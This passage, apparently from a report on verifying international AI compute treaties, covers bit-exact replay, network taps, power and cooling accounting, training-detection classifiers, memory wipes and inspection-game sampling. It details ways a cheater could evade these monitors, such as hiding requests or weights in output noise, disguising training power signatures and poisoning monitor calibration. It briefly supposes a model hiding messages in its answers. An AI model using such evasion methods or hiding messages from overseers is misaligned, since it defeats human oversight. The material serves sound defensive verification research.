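| Packets per 10-millisecond window on one fast link, before the fix | 1.9 kilobits per second | 26 years |
| Connections broken off by faked hardware failures | About 600 bits per day | 7 million years |

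A tolerance that looks tiny for one token is therefore far too loose for a whole site. To close this gap, the auditing environment must reproduce the original numbers exactly.

The numbers differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software.

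*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether that order varies at random. The experiments used ordinary versions of two popular programs for running models, on rented Nvidia chips. Under the same conditions, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on different A100s from two cloud companies. The only exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Switching to another routine solved the problem.

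To make a job repeatable, the Prover has to avoid such races and record:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how it divided the model among the chips;
- the versions of all the software, including custom routines;
- the random seed and other settings for choosing tokens;
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together.

Most of these stay the same for long periods. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference in Cankaya's tests.

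The auditing environment doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and checked it on a complete pass through a model with four billion parameters. China's computer could therefore reproduce the arithmetic of an American chip without using one, which matters when the two states are rivals. The program has not yet been optimised for speed.

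Exact replay can also expose some hidden work. If the Prover declared a batch of 32 requests but secretly added eight more, the rounding errors in the declared answers would often change. But Cankaya sometimes found identical results for neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five. When the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the results. A Prover could look for such cases and hide extra requests in them.

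### Comparing answers statistically

If exact replay isn't possible, the Verifier can test whether the differences are small enough to be numerical noise. *DiFR* (2025) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the Prover followed its declared specification and the differences are noise, or it changed something, such as the weights, the precision or the way it chose tokens.

The Verifier runs the declared model over a batch of recorded questions and answers, then calculates a score for how far the answers depart from the model's predictions. A score above a threshold counts as a deviation. Because the answers already exist, the model can process all their tokens in parallel, which is much faster than regenerating them one by one.

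Statistical comparison requires less of the Prover's software, and it may be good enough for a regulator checking that a company serves the model it advertises. For training, Baker and colleagues note that in some experiments the hardware's random variation looked small compared with the signs of cheating. But the tolerance in the table is too large when a state is trying to smuggle out a model. In that case, the parties should use statistical tests only until they have made the software repeatable.

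### Putting a ceiling on unexplained information

Another 2026 design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, allows for imperfect replay and measures how much the imperfection could hide. All traffic from the Prover's chips passes through the Verifier's interlock, a device that records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The Verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the Prover must then show that a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.

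The more accurately the output can be predicted, the less hidden information it can carry. A token carries none if the permitted computation allows only that token, while a choice between two equally likely tokens can carry one bit. The parties could therefore agree on a maximum number of unexplained bits instead of requiring the output to match the prediction exactly. At the example site, cutting the unexplained information from 0.1 to 0.001 bits per token would lengthen the time needed to smuggle out a 200-gigabyte model from 22 hours to 93 days.

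The design offers three ways to repeat the computation in confidence, each with a different burden.

| How the recomputation happens | What the parties have to ensure |
|---|---|
| The Prover recomputes inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls | The Prover's machines get no help from outside and cannot fake the result |
| The Verifier recomputes inside an enclosure that the Prover controls | The Verifier's machines cannot leak what they read |
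| The Prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof | The proof covers the right computation and is affordable |

Cankaya's auditing environment comes closest to combining the first two, since both sides' machines repeat the work and their results must match. This takes more equipment, but neither side has to accept the other's answer. The interlock's main advantage is that it gives the parties a meaningful number before exact replay works everywhere. It is still a proposal, with only an outline for a prototype.

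### Zero-knowledge proofs in place of the auditing environment

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. For the translation, the Prover could prove that the committed model, given the committed contract, produces the recorded answer. The Verifier would check the proof on its own computer, usually within seconds. Its machines would never handle the plaintext, so this part of the work would not need a guarded room.

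The difficulty is that the proofs take a long time to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives a proving time of 803 seconds on a single A100 for one pass through 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one A100 could produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya argues that this may already be useful, because the Verifier needs only a random sample. Setting aside 100 chips, or 0.1 per cent of the example site, would give nearly 11,000 proofs a day. Larger models would take longer, and proving a single step of fine-tuning takes roughly 1,000 times as long as running it.

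These systems are quickly getting faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also lists a commercial system that handles 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That is about 20 times faster per token than the older figure, but the two systems differ too much for an exact comparison.

Besides being slow, the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so their results don't exactly match those of a chip that rounds after every addition. Reproducing this rounding inside a proof is still an open problem, and until someone solves it, there will be some room to hide messages in the answers. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a company may want to keep secret.

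Even a perfect proof would replace only the recomputation, so the taps would still be needed. For now, the auditing environment is the better choice for most checks, and proofs are best kept for records that the Prover refuses to show to any foreign machine.

### Hidden work inside the taps

Taps on a site's outside links cannot stop secret work inside it. Suppose one pod of 400 chips secretly trains a model. It would need about 20 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 72 days to reach 10^24. The heavy training traffic would never leave the pod. The tap would record fewer answers to customers than 400 chips should produce, but the Prover could blame the shortfall on low demand.

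The finished model might be too large to smuggle out, but the Prover could use it where it is. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden incoming messages, so the Prover could easily send it questions. The answers can be short, and a page of 2,000 characters takes only 16 seconds to send at one kilobit per second. A secret model that gives military advice or finds software flaws could therefore be valuable without leaving the building.

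The Verifier therefore needs evidence of how busy the chips were. Replay also helps here because it confirms each declared job's batch size and software, which the Verifier can use to estimate how long the job should have taken. This makes it harder for the Prover to inflate the computing time of declared jobs, a trick that Baker and colleagues also warn about. Memory challenges, which test what a machine holds in memory, could provide more evidence.

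Declared training needs much larger monitored zones. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, so the zone may have to contain the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the links inside the cluster. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's total cost, and taps on the internal links about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. If the example site cost $5 billion, the outside taps would cost less than $500,000 and the internal taps about $10 million to $75 million. The internal taps would also have to sample the traffic at random, because recording all of it would be too difficult.

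The link limits that Scher and Thiergart favour may be enough if the aim is only to keep pods from training together. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which such limits separated training from answering users. However, link limits cannot show which model produced an answer or what the answer was for.

All these designs also assume that data can leave only through the monitored links. A server could instead send signals by radio, through the power lines or with sound. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the fastest of these hidden physical channels and recommends jamming and filters. Blocking every leak is probably impossible, but if leaks were held to one kilobit per second, stealing a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50 years.

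These defences also need protection. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, inspectors must check the enclosures and jammers for tampering. Cankaya's design also requires continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cables and everyone who enters.

### Objections to the reference architecture

Critics have argued that exact replay requires too much of the Prover. A single library update, or one custom routine with a race condition, could keep the replay from matching the original run. If the monitored software became slow and hard to change, companies would have a reason to move even their honest work to unmonitored chips.

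When a model is answering users, the evidence largely favours Cankaya. The bit-exact experiments used ordinary software at its normal speed. Earlier software that gave the same results at every batch size ran about 20 per cent slower, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports little slowdown with its newer version. The parties would still have to archive old software, because major updates changed some of the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

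The objection is stronger for training, which Cankaya's experiments did not cover. Each training step depends on the one before, so a small difference can grow. The auditing environment could start from a saved checkpoint and repeat one segment, as Shavit proposed, but it would need enough computing power and a full record of how thousands of chips worked together. The parties should begin with the checks on answers, where exact replay already works, and accept a tolerance for training until someone demonstrates exact replay there too.

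Cankaya wants the auditing environment to look for forbidden uses as well as forbidden models, with AI programs judging the records. Another criticism is that these programs will make mistakes, and a Prover could hide real violations among the false alarms until the Verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. Cankaya acknowledges the danger and calls for tests to identify common errors and for an agreed procedure to investigate each alarm, but leaves the details open.

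This is a serious problem for a rule against using AI in, say, secret influence campaigns. It matters much less for the example 10^26 FLOP rule or a list of approved models, because the environment can check the weights against a hash without judging anyone's intent. A first agreement should use rules like these last two.

The architecture also assumes that only people cheat. If a declared model pursued its own aims and hid messages in its answers, replay would reproduce those answers exactly and reveal no problem. The deterrent would fail too, since such a model may not care whether its owner is caught. Detecting this would require testing the model itself. The auditing environment could run such tests, but Cankaya does not specify them.

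Training across several sites is harder to verify because the sites must exchange far more data than the taps normally handle. The Verifier could require hashes of the data leaving one monitored site to match hashes of the data arriving at another. If hashing everything proved too expensive, it could sample fibres at random without telling the Prover which ones. But long cables between cities are harder to guard than a building, so a treaty would be easier to verify if it confined each large training run to one site.

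## Comparing chip reports with power, heat and network measurements

To find secret work that stays inside a pod and never crosses its tap, the Verifier can use compute accounting, the counterpart of the material balance at a nuclear plant:

remainder = capacity − declared work that passed its checks − capacity verified as idle

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by their normal speed and by the length of the period. Suppose that over 30 days the example site declares enough work to occupy 80,000 chips, and the Verifier confirms that another 10,000 stood idle.

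| Term | 10^24 FLOP in 30 days | Where the figure comes from | How the Prover could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 103.7 | Chip count and speed tests | Hiding chips |
| Declared and checked work | 82.9 | Tap records and re-execution | Padding jobs or running them slowly |
| Verified idle time | 10.4 | Power meters and memory challenges | Making busy chips look idle |
| Remainder | 10.4 | The other three terms | – |

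The Prover has to explain the remainder, which equals a month's work by 10,000 chips. Some of it may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and sit idle while waiting for data.

Four kinds of instrument can test the explanation. The chips' counters give the most direct figures, but the Prover may control the firmware that reports them. The Verifier's power meters show the site's overall load.

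Cooling data provides a second estimate of power use, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Carrying away 100 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2.4 tonnes of water per second. An error of 0.1°C in the temperature rise would hide 1 MW, so the method is no more precise than a good electricity meter. It is still useful because electricity from a hidden generator or a cable that bypasses the meter would also end up heating the water.

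Traffic volume gives a rough check on chips that serve customers. Ten thousand chips that can each generate 2,000 tokens per second should produce 20 million per second in total, unless demand is low.

### Why efficiency matters more than the meter

A meter that reads 1 per cent low at 100 MW misses 1 MW, enough to run 1,000 chips. In a year those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below the 10^26 limit and about half of the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that each set of checks should detect.

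Even with a perfect meter, if the declared work could have been done with 10 per cent less computing than the Prover claims, 10,000 chips would be free for other work. They could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and break the limit. To detect 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP within a year, the Verifier has to keep the total uncertainty below 2 per cent, which a better meter alone will not achieve.

Estimates of power use based on equipment labels would be far too imprecise. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18 per cent below its rating of 10.2 kilowatts. A Verifier that expected every declared server to draw its rated power would overlook enough electricity to run roughly one hidden server for every five declared.

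The energy needed for each operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy a machine uses into three parts:

energy = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead

The Verifier knows only the total and the number of declared operations. It has to accept any total that honest work could plausibly need, so a cheater does the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the savings on hidden work:

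most hidden operations = (range in energy per declared operation × declared operations + range in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia A100 chips, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending largely on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. Further tests compared pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. One job did only the declared operations, on numbers that take more energy to multiply. The other did the same declared operations on numbers that take less energy, and added hidden work. The hidden work reached 41 per cent of the chip's peak capacity without pushing total energy use above what a job with no hidden work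 could have used.

The theoretical worst case is higher, but it falls as the Verifier learns more or can assume more about the cheater, as the table shows.

| What the Verifier knows or assumes, added row by row | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out, as a share of peak capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 34% |
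| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the realistic AI calculations tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 5.9% |

(The first figure exceeds 100 per cent because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.)

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, because a chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, which changes the energy used per operation. Without it, Kimpson and colleagues find that re-execution barely helps and the worst case stays near 100 per cent. They know of no way for a Verifier to measure the clock speed today, though an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions.

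Even 5.9 per cent of peak is a lot of computation at the example site. The chips there sustain only 40 per cent of their peak speed, so it equals the normal output of about 15,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. This estimate is rough because the experiments used individual A100s and the paper gives no bound for a whole facility. The estimate also assumes that the cheater can achieve every advantage at once. Still, power readings cannot account for all the site's computation without good evidence about the declared jobs.

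### Padded and duplicated work

Besides running declared jobs slowly, a Prover can pad them by doing the same calculation twice. Re-execution would confirm that both copies were correct, even though only one was needed. Baker and colleagues identify duplicated operations as a problem for compute accounting.

Some duplication is legitimate, since training software often repeats calculations to save memory and a run that crashes may have to redo several hours of work. But a false crash report could also hide a secret run, because seven hours of computation across the whole example site is enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The Verifier should therefore require commitments to checkpoints from the lost period and re-execute part of that work, as it would for a successful run.

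For all other jobs, the Verifier should credit only the computing that an efficient operator would have needed and leave the rest in the remainder. Baker and colleagues list working out that amount as an open research problem. It requires estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given job and cluster, and the power draw at that efficiency.

Until better models exist, inspectors could watch a short run with the declared software before a large job starts and record its speed and energy use. If the job later ran 10 per cent slower, the Prover would have to explain why. The Prover could slow down the test too, so the Verifier should repeat it on its own machines. Cankaya suggests going further by simulating how heavily the declared jobs should use the chips' processors and memory, then comparing the result with the tokens or training updates those jobs produced.

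### Recognising training by its power draw

Power readings can also suggest what kind of work is missing from the chip reports. In each training step, the chips run data through the model, then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing. They then update the weights, and power dips briefly while each chip waits for its memory. In a large run, thousands of chips also pause together to exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

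Ansari cites an older result in which a classifier recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody in those tests was trying to deceive the classifier. Several experiments in 2026 included deliberate disguises.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of the chips' own counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained their classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the attacker could inspect the classifier and pause training whenever a copy of the classifier flagged it. The method would suit a cloud company monitoring its customers, but a state that owns the chips could forge the counter readings.

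Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power without the counters by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 1,610 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary use of a model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Adding a test for the dip in power during weight updates raised detection of this disguise to at least 98 per cent.

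Both classifiers need examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work an H200 was allowed to do, including idling, and flagged anything that looked different. This suits a treaty well because the Verifier doesn't have to predict every way of disguising training.

A treaty would be easier to run with one power meter for the whole site than with a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whole-site metering on simulated data. Their program follows the once-a-second rhythm in the power draw even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so monthly or hourly electricity records would be too coarse.

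| Experiment | Evidence | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected before the extra test |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | All 188 hidden training episodes detected, typically in 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of recordings detected, but no test of diluted LoRA |
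| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run that would otherwise take 10,000 chips 289 days would take between 400 and 940 days. In the simulated site, the most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. On a small real model, training with this disguise took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. A cheater who fools the classifier this way leaves more computing unaccounted for, which is a good reason to use both the classifier and the accounts.

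Batteries are a cheaper way to hide the chips' pattern of work and pauses from a site meter. They could charge when the chips pause and discharge when the chips work, so that the site's load looks steady. Data centres may install such batteries to help the power grid, so finding them would not prove that the site is hiding anything. The Verifier would need a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, where the pattern would still appear.

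Kimpson's method has a different weakness. The Prover runs the chips while the Verifier records their permitted work to calibrate the monitor, so the Prover could slip in some training. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration recordings left the monitor unable to detect the best-disguised run, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors should therefore watch the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and later run known training jobs to check that the monitor still detects them. These test jobs must resemble a disguised run, because the compromised monitor still detected ordinary training.

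None of these experiments measured a large cluster. The two that used probes each tested one chip, and the models in Kimpson's recordings had only 168 million parameters. For now, an alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that no training took place.

AI programs can help inspectors read this data. Cankaya describes an inspector agent built by Hausenloy and Li, which uses Anthropic's Claude to examine records of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature. It gives a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that led to the verdict. In a demonstration, it judged whether a chip was training a model and how large the model was. Such an agent could sort through thousands of alarms, but forged counters could mislead it too.

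More realistic tests are under way. The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with repeated computation, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

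### Proving that chips are idle

An idle chip is easy to recognise if it has its own power meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested A100s that drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, compared with about 370 watts for a fully loaded A100 in their work on data-centre power. With a shared meter, it is harder to tell whether every chip is idle. Across 10,000 idle chips, the 33-watt range adds up to 0.33 MW, enough to run 330 chips at the example site. The simplest solution is to switch off whole racks and have inspectors seal the switches.

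If the Prover wants to keep the chips ready for use, the Verifier can check their memory with a memory challenge, asking a machine for randomly chosen pieces of data and timing the answers. To prove that a chip holds no hidden model, the parties first fill its entire memory with random noise. The noise must be incompressible, or the Prover could store it in part of the memory and use the rest. If every piece comes back correctly and on time, the chip has no room for anything else.

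A cheater could keep the noise on another server and fetch each piece when asked. Reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. Cankaya expects that a carefully designed device could measure this difference, but knows of no demonstration over a data-centre network. Until someone demonstrates this, inspectors should disconnect a pod from the others before challenging it. The Prover must also be unable to predict the noise or recreate it from a short formula. Otherwise, it could calculate the answers without storing the data.

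Filling the memory with noise also wipes whatever was there. At 80 gigabytes each, 400 H100s have 32 terabytes of main memory. Sending that much noise over a 100-gigabit link would take about 43 minutes, in line with Cankaya's estimate of tens of minutes for a pod. Filling solid-state drives would take hours. If each of the example site's 250 pods lost four hours a month to wiping, the site would lose about 0.6 per cent of its capacity.

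Amodo has begun the first practical tests of memory wipes, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work. It is still unclear whether a cheater could hide data in spare areas of a drive that ordinary software cannot erase.

Wipes would be especially useful combined with taps. Regular wipes could force a cheater to keep bringing the erased secret model back into the pod through a monitored link, where a 200-gigabyte file that matched no declared model would be hard to explain.

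### Resolving a mismatch

Suppose the Prover declares that 90,000 chips are working and 10,000 are idle, and the chips' counters show the same. If each working chip and its share of the server draw 1 kW, and each idle chip and its share draw 0.2 kW, the site should use 92 MW. The meter reads 100 MW, which is what the site would use if all 100,000 chips were working.

The Verifier should trust its own instruments first and the chips' counters last. Counters that support the Prover's story could be forged. Counters that contradict it deserve more attention, because a cheater has little reason to forge evidence against itself. The investigation could then go as follows:

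1. The Prover preserves its traffic records and commits to the contents of the idle chips' memory. This has to come before any wipe, which would destroy the evidence.
2. The Verifier compares the meter with the cooling data. If the water is carrying away 100 MW, the extra power is real. If it is carrying away 92 MW, the meter is probably wrong and needs recalibrating.
3. Rack meters show where the extra power goes. An increase spread evenly across the site could come from hot weather or unusually demanding jobs, but neither would explain 8 MW in the racks that are supposed to be idle.
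4. The auditing environment repeats a sample of the declared jobs on the same type of chip, at the same clock speed, and measures the energy. If the jobs need 9 per cent more than expected, they account for the whole gap.
5. If the gap remains, the Verifier has the auditing environment examine the preserved memory and then challenges the idle chips without warning.

Some results should trigger an immediate on-site inspection. For example, if the cooling water carries away clearly more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the site is probably also drawing power through an unmetered cable, which the Prover could remove while the two sides argue. A refused memory challenge or missing records should also trigger an immediate inspection.

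In other cases, the compute limit determines how long the Verifier can wait before sending inspectors. The 10,000 chips would need 72 days to perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so if the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the parties could spend two weeks on remote checks first. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same chips could finish a forbidden run in less than three days, so inspectors would have to set out on the first day.

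A mismatch between chip reports and measurements may have an innocent cause, as may a broken seal at a nuclear plant. Cankaya warns that cheaters have less to fear if they can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that an agreement will collapse if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The procedure for investigating a mismatch therefore has to end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

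Sometimes the evidence won't support either finding. The parties could then count the unexplained work against the Prover's limit, as they would after a monitoring failure. At the example site, 10,000 unexplained chips would add 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the count each week, so a Prover that kept blaming a faulty meter would have a strong reason to fix it.

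## Calculating the chance that a violation is caught

Inspectors cannot examine all 100,000 chips at the example site on every visit, and an auditing environment cannot re-execute every job. Both rely on random samples, so the parties need to know how large a sample must be to be likely to catch a cheater.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a site has N chips and the Prover has diverted d of them, either by leaving dummies in their place or by using them for undeclared work. Inspectors check n chips at random. They miss the violation only if every diverted chip is among those they didn't pick. The first diverted chip escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on:

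chance of missing all d = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − d + 1))

These factors are nearly equal, so little accuracy is lost by replacing every denominator with the middle one, N − (d − 1)/2. If b is the chance of missing the violation that the parties are willing to accept, solving for n gives the sampling rule:

n = (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − b^(1/d))

With 10,000 diverted chips and b at 5 per cent, the first bracket is 95,000.5 and the second is 0.0002995. Their product is 28.5, so 29 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection. The basic formula in the IAEA's glossary omits the (d − 1)/2 term and gives 30 checks. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three samples compared with the IAEA's method.

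| Diverted chips | What they could do in a year | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 29 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 149 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 298 |
| 80 | 10^24 FLOP | about 3,700 |

One diverted chip is enough to fail the inspection. Nuclear inspectors use the same principle. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, where a state would have to take 15 to obtain a significant quantity. Checking five assemblies gives a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one of the dummies that replaced them.

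The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of chips diverted than on the size of the site. A site with a million chips, a tenth of them diverted, would also need 29 checks. The Verifier can therefore save a lot of work by treating several sites as one. If the Prover diverted 1,000 chips at each of ten sites like the one in the example, 299 checks spread across all ten would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one diverted chip. To have that chance at every site, the Verifier would need 298 checks at each.

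### Checks that sometimes fail

The rule assumes that a check always exposes a diverted chip. If it does so only half the time, the 10,000 diverted chips count as 5,000. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, describes how the IAEA's method makes this adjustment. The inspectors then need 59 checks. Each check has roughly a 5 per cent chance of exposing the Prover, so the chance that all 59 fail to do so is about 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent.

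A check might work only half the time because its result is partly random, in which case repeating it on the same chip would help. It might also work only half the time because half the dummies are good enough to pass every time. The number of checks needed is the same in both cases, but in the second, repeating them on the same chips would achieve nothing. If the Prover improved the other half of the dummies too, no sample would be large enough to catch them.

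A Prover could also divert a tenth of the time of all 100,000 chips. Every chip in the sample would then be partly diverted, but the inspectors would need a check precise enough to detect that a tenth of a chip's work was missing. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of detecting this, they would again need to sample about 59 chips.

The chance of detection also depends on when inspectors check. If a chip does seven hours of secret work, they can catch it in the act only by checking it during those hours. One check at a random time in a 30-day month has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. To detect undeclared work, the Verifier should therefore sample stored records, such as traffic hashes and power readings. The sampling rule still applies, with N as the number of records.

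### Choosing when to inspect

A real cheater can watch the inspectors and choose when to cheat, whereas the calculations so far have treated the diversion as fixed. Game theorists study this problem through inspection games, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents as an extension of statistical testing. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces these games to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, when the United States wanted to monitor arms control agreements with the Soviet Union.

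von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains and extends Dresher's game. An inspector has to spread a few visits over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the visits and cheat in one period, and the inspector catches it only by visiting during that period. This describes computation better than it describes plutonium, which would still be missing at the next visit.

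Suppose the inspector can make one visit in four quarters, and a cheater gains 1 if it escapes and loses 1 if it is caught.

- If the inspector picks a quarter with equal probability, the cheater can wait for the visit and cheat afterwards. It fails only if the visit comes in the last quarter, so its expected gain is 0.75.
- The best schedule for a single visit gives the last quarter a 40 per cent chance and each of the others 20 per cent. The expected gain falls to 0.6.
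- If the inspector instead draws lots every quarter, with a one in four chance of a visit each time, the average is still one visit a year. But the cheater can never be sure that the visits are over, and its expected gain falls to 0.5.

A fixed annual quota of inspections weakens a treaty, because the Prover knows when the quota has run out. If the parties insist on a quota, the Verifier should keep some visits for the end of the year.

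Von Stengel also lets the violator cheat repeatedly for different rewards, as a state might steal nuclear material in stages until it had enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each theft is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which the inspector wouldn't know. The inspector does even better by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the other side then complies for as long as visits remain. The Verifier could show that it had kept to its schedule by sending the Prover a hash of the schedule in January and revealing the dates in December.

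Random visits can still become predictable. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) notes that Munich checked about as many public transport passengers as theory recommends, yet the fines did not cover the inspectors' costs. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start work. A Prover that issues the inspectors' visas would have an even bigger advantage, because it would know about them before they arrived.

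### How much detection is enough to deter

A verification regime succeeds best when it has nothing to find. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. The simplest model needs only three numbers. A violator gains g if it escapes and loses c if the Verifier catches it, both measured against complying. If the detection probability is p, the violator can expect:

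(1 − p) × g − p × c

Complying is the better choice when this is below zero, which means:

p > g ÷ (g + c)

| Gain and loss | Detection needed | Checks if 10,000 chips are diverted | Checks if 1,000 are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is three times the gain | 25% | 3 | 29 |
| Loss equals the gain | 50% | 7 | 69 |
| Gain is 19 times the loss | 95% | 29 | 298 |
| Gain is 99 times the loss | 99% | 44 | 458 |

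Working out which row applies is much harder than carrying out the checks, which require few resources even in the last row. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage might value the gain so highly that even a 99 per cent chance of being caught would not deter it.

Detection also has to lead to consequences. If other states acted on only half the violations they discovered, and the violator kept its gain from the rest, the effective probability would be half of p. When the loss equals the gain, even perfect detection would then only reach the 50 per cent threshold. Agreeing on penalties in advance may therefore deter violations more than adding another monitoring device would.

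False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest states. If a complying state has a probability α of a false alarm that costs it f, the condition becomes:

p > (g + α × f) ÷ (g + c)

Suppose a party would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected violation, and a false alarm would do it half as much harm as being caught. A 14 per cent false-alarm rate then raises the chance of detection needed to deter a violation from 50 to 54 per cent.

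A more serious problem, according to Avenhaus, is that if the state always complied, verification would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would be better off stopping. The state would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector commit to verifying every time and announce its alarm threshold in advance, set to give the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating. A treaty should therefore make routine checks compulsory, so that years without a violation don't become a reason to cancel them.

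### Do states fear exposure?

This model assumes what the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell called a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it has a good chance of going unnoticed. Cankaya builds an AI verification system around this idea because a party that must stay hidden is defeated if it is caught even once, while an openly hostile attacker can keep trying.

The longer a violation takes, the more chances the Verifier has to catch it. If a secret run at a tenth of the example site had a 10 per cent chance of exposure each week, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting all 289 days unnoticed. But this calculation assumes that the chance of exposure in one week doesn't depend on what happened in earlier weeks. A method that fools the monitors in the first week will probably fool them in the second, especially if the Prover has rehearsed it on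 copies of the equipment.

The historical evidence that states fear exposure is mixed. Iraq worked hard to hide its nuclear programme before 1991, which suggests that it feared the consequences of discovery. The Soviet Union, however, built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and was far too big to hide from satellites. The United States spotted it in 1983, and Moscow denied the violation until 1989. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that their samples from North Korea did not match the country's declaration. North Korea refused a special inspection, eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

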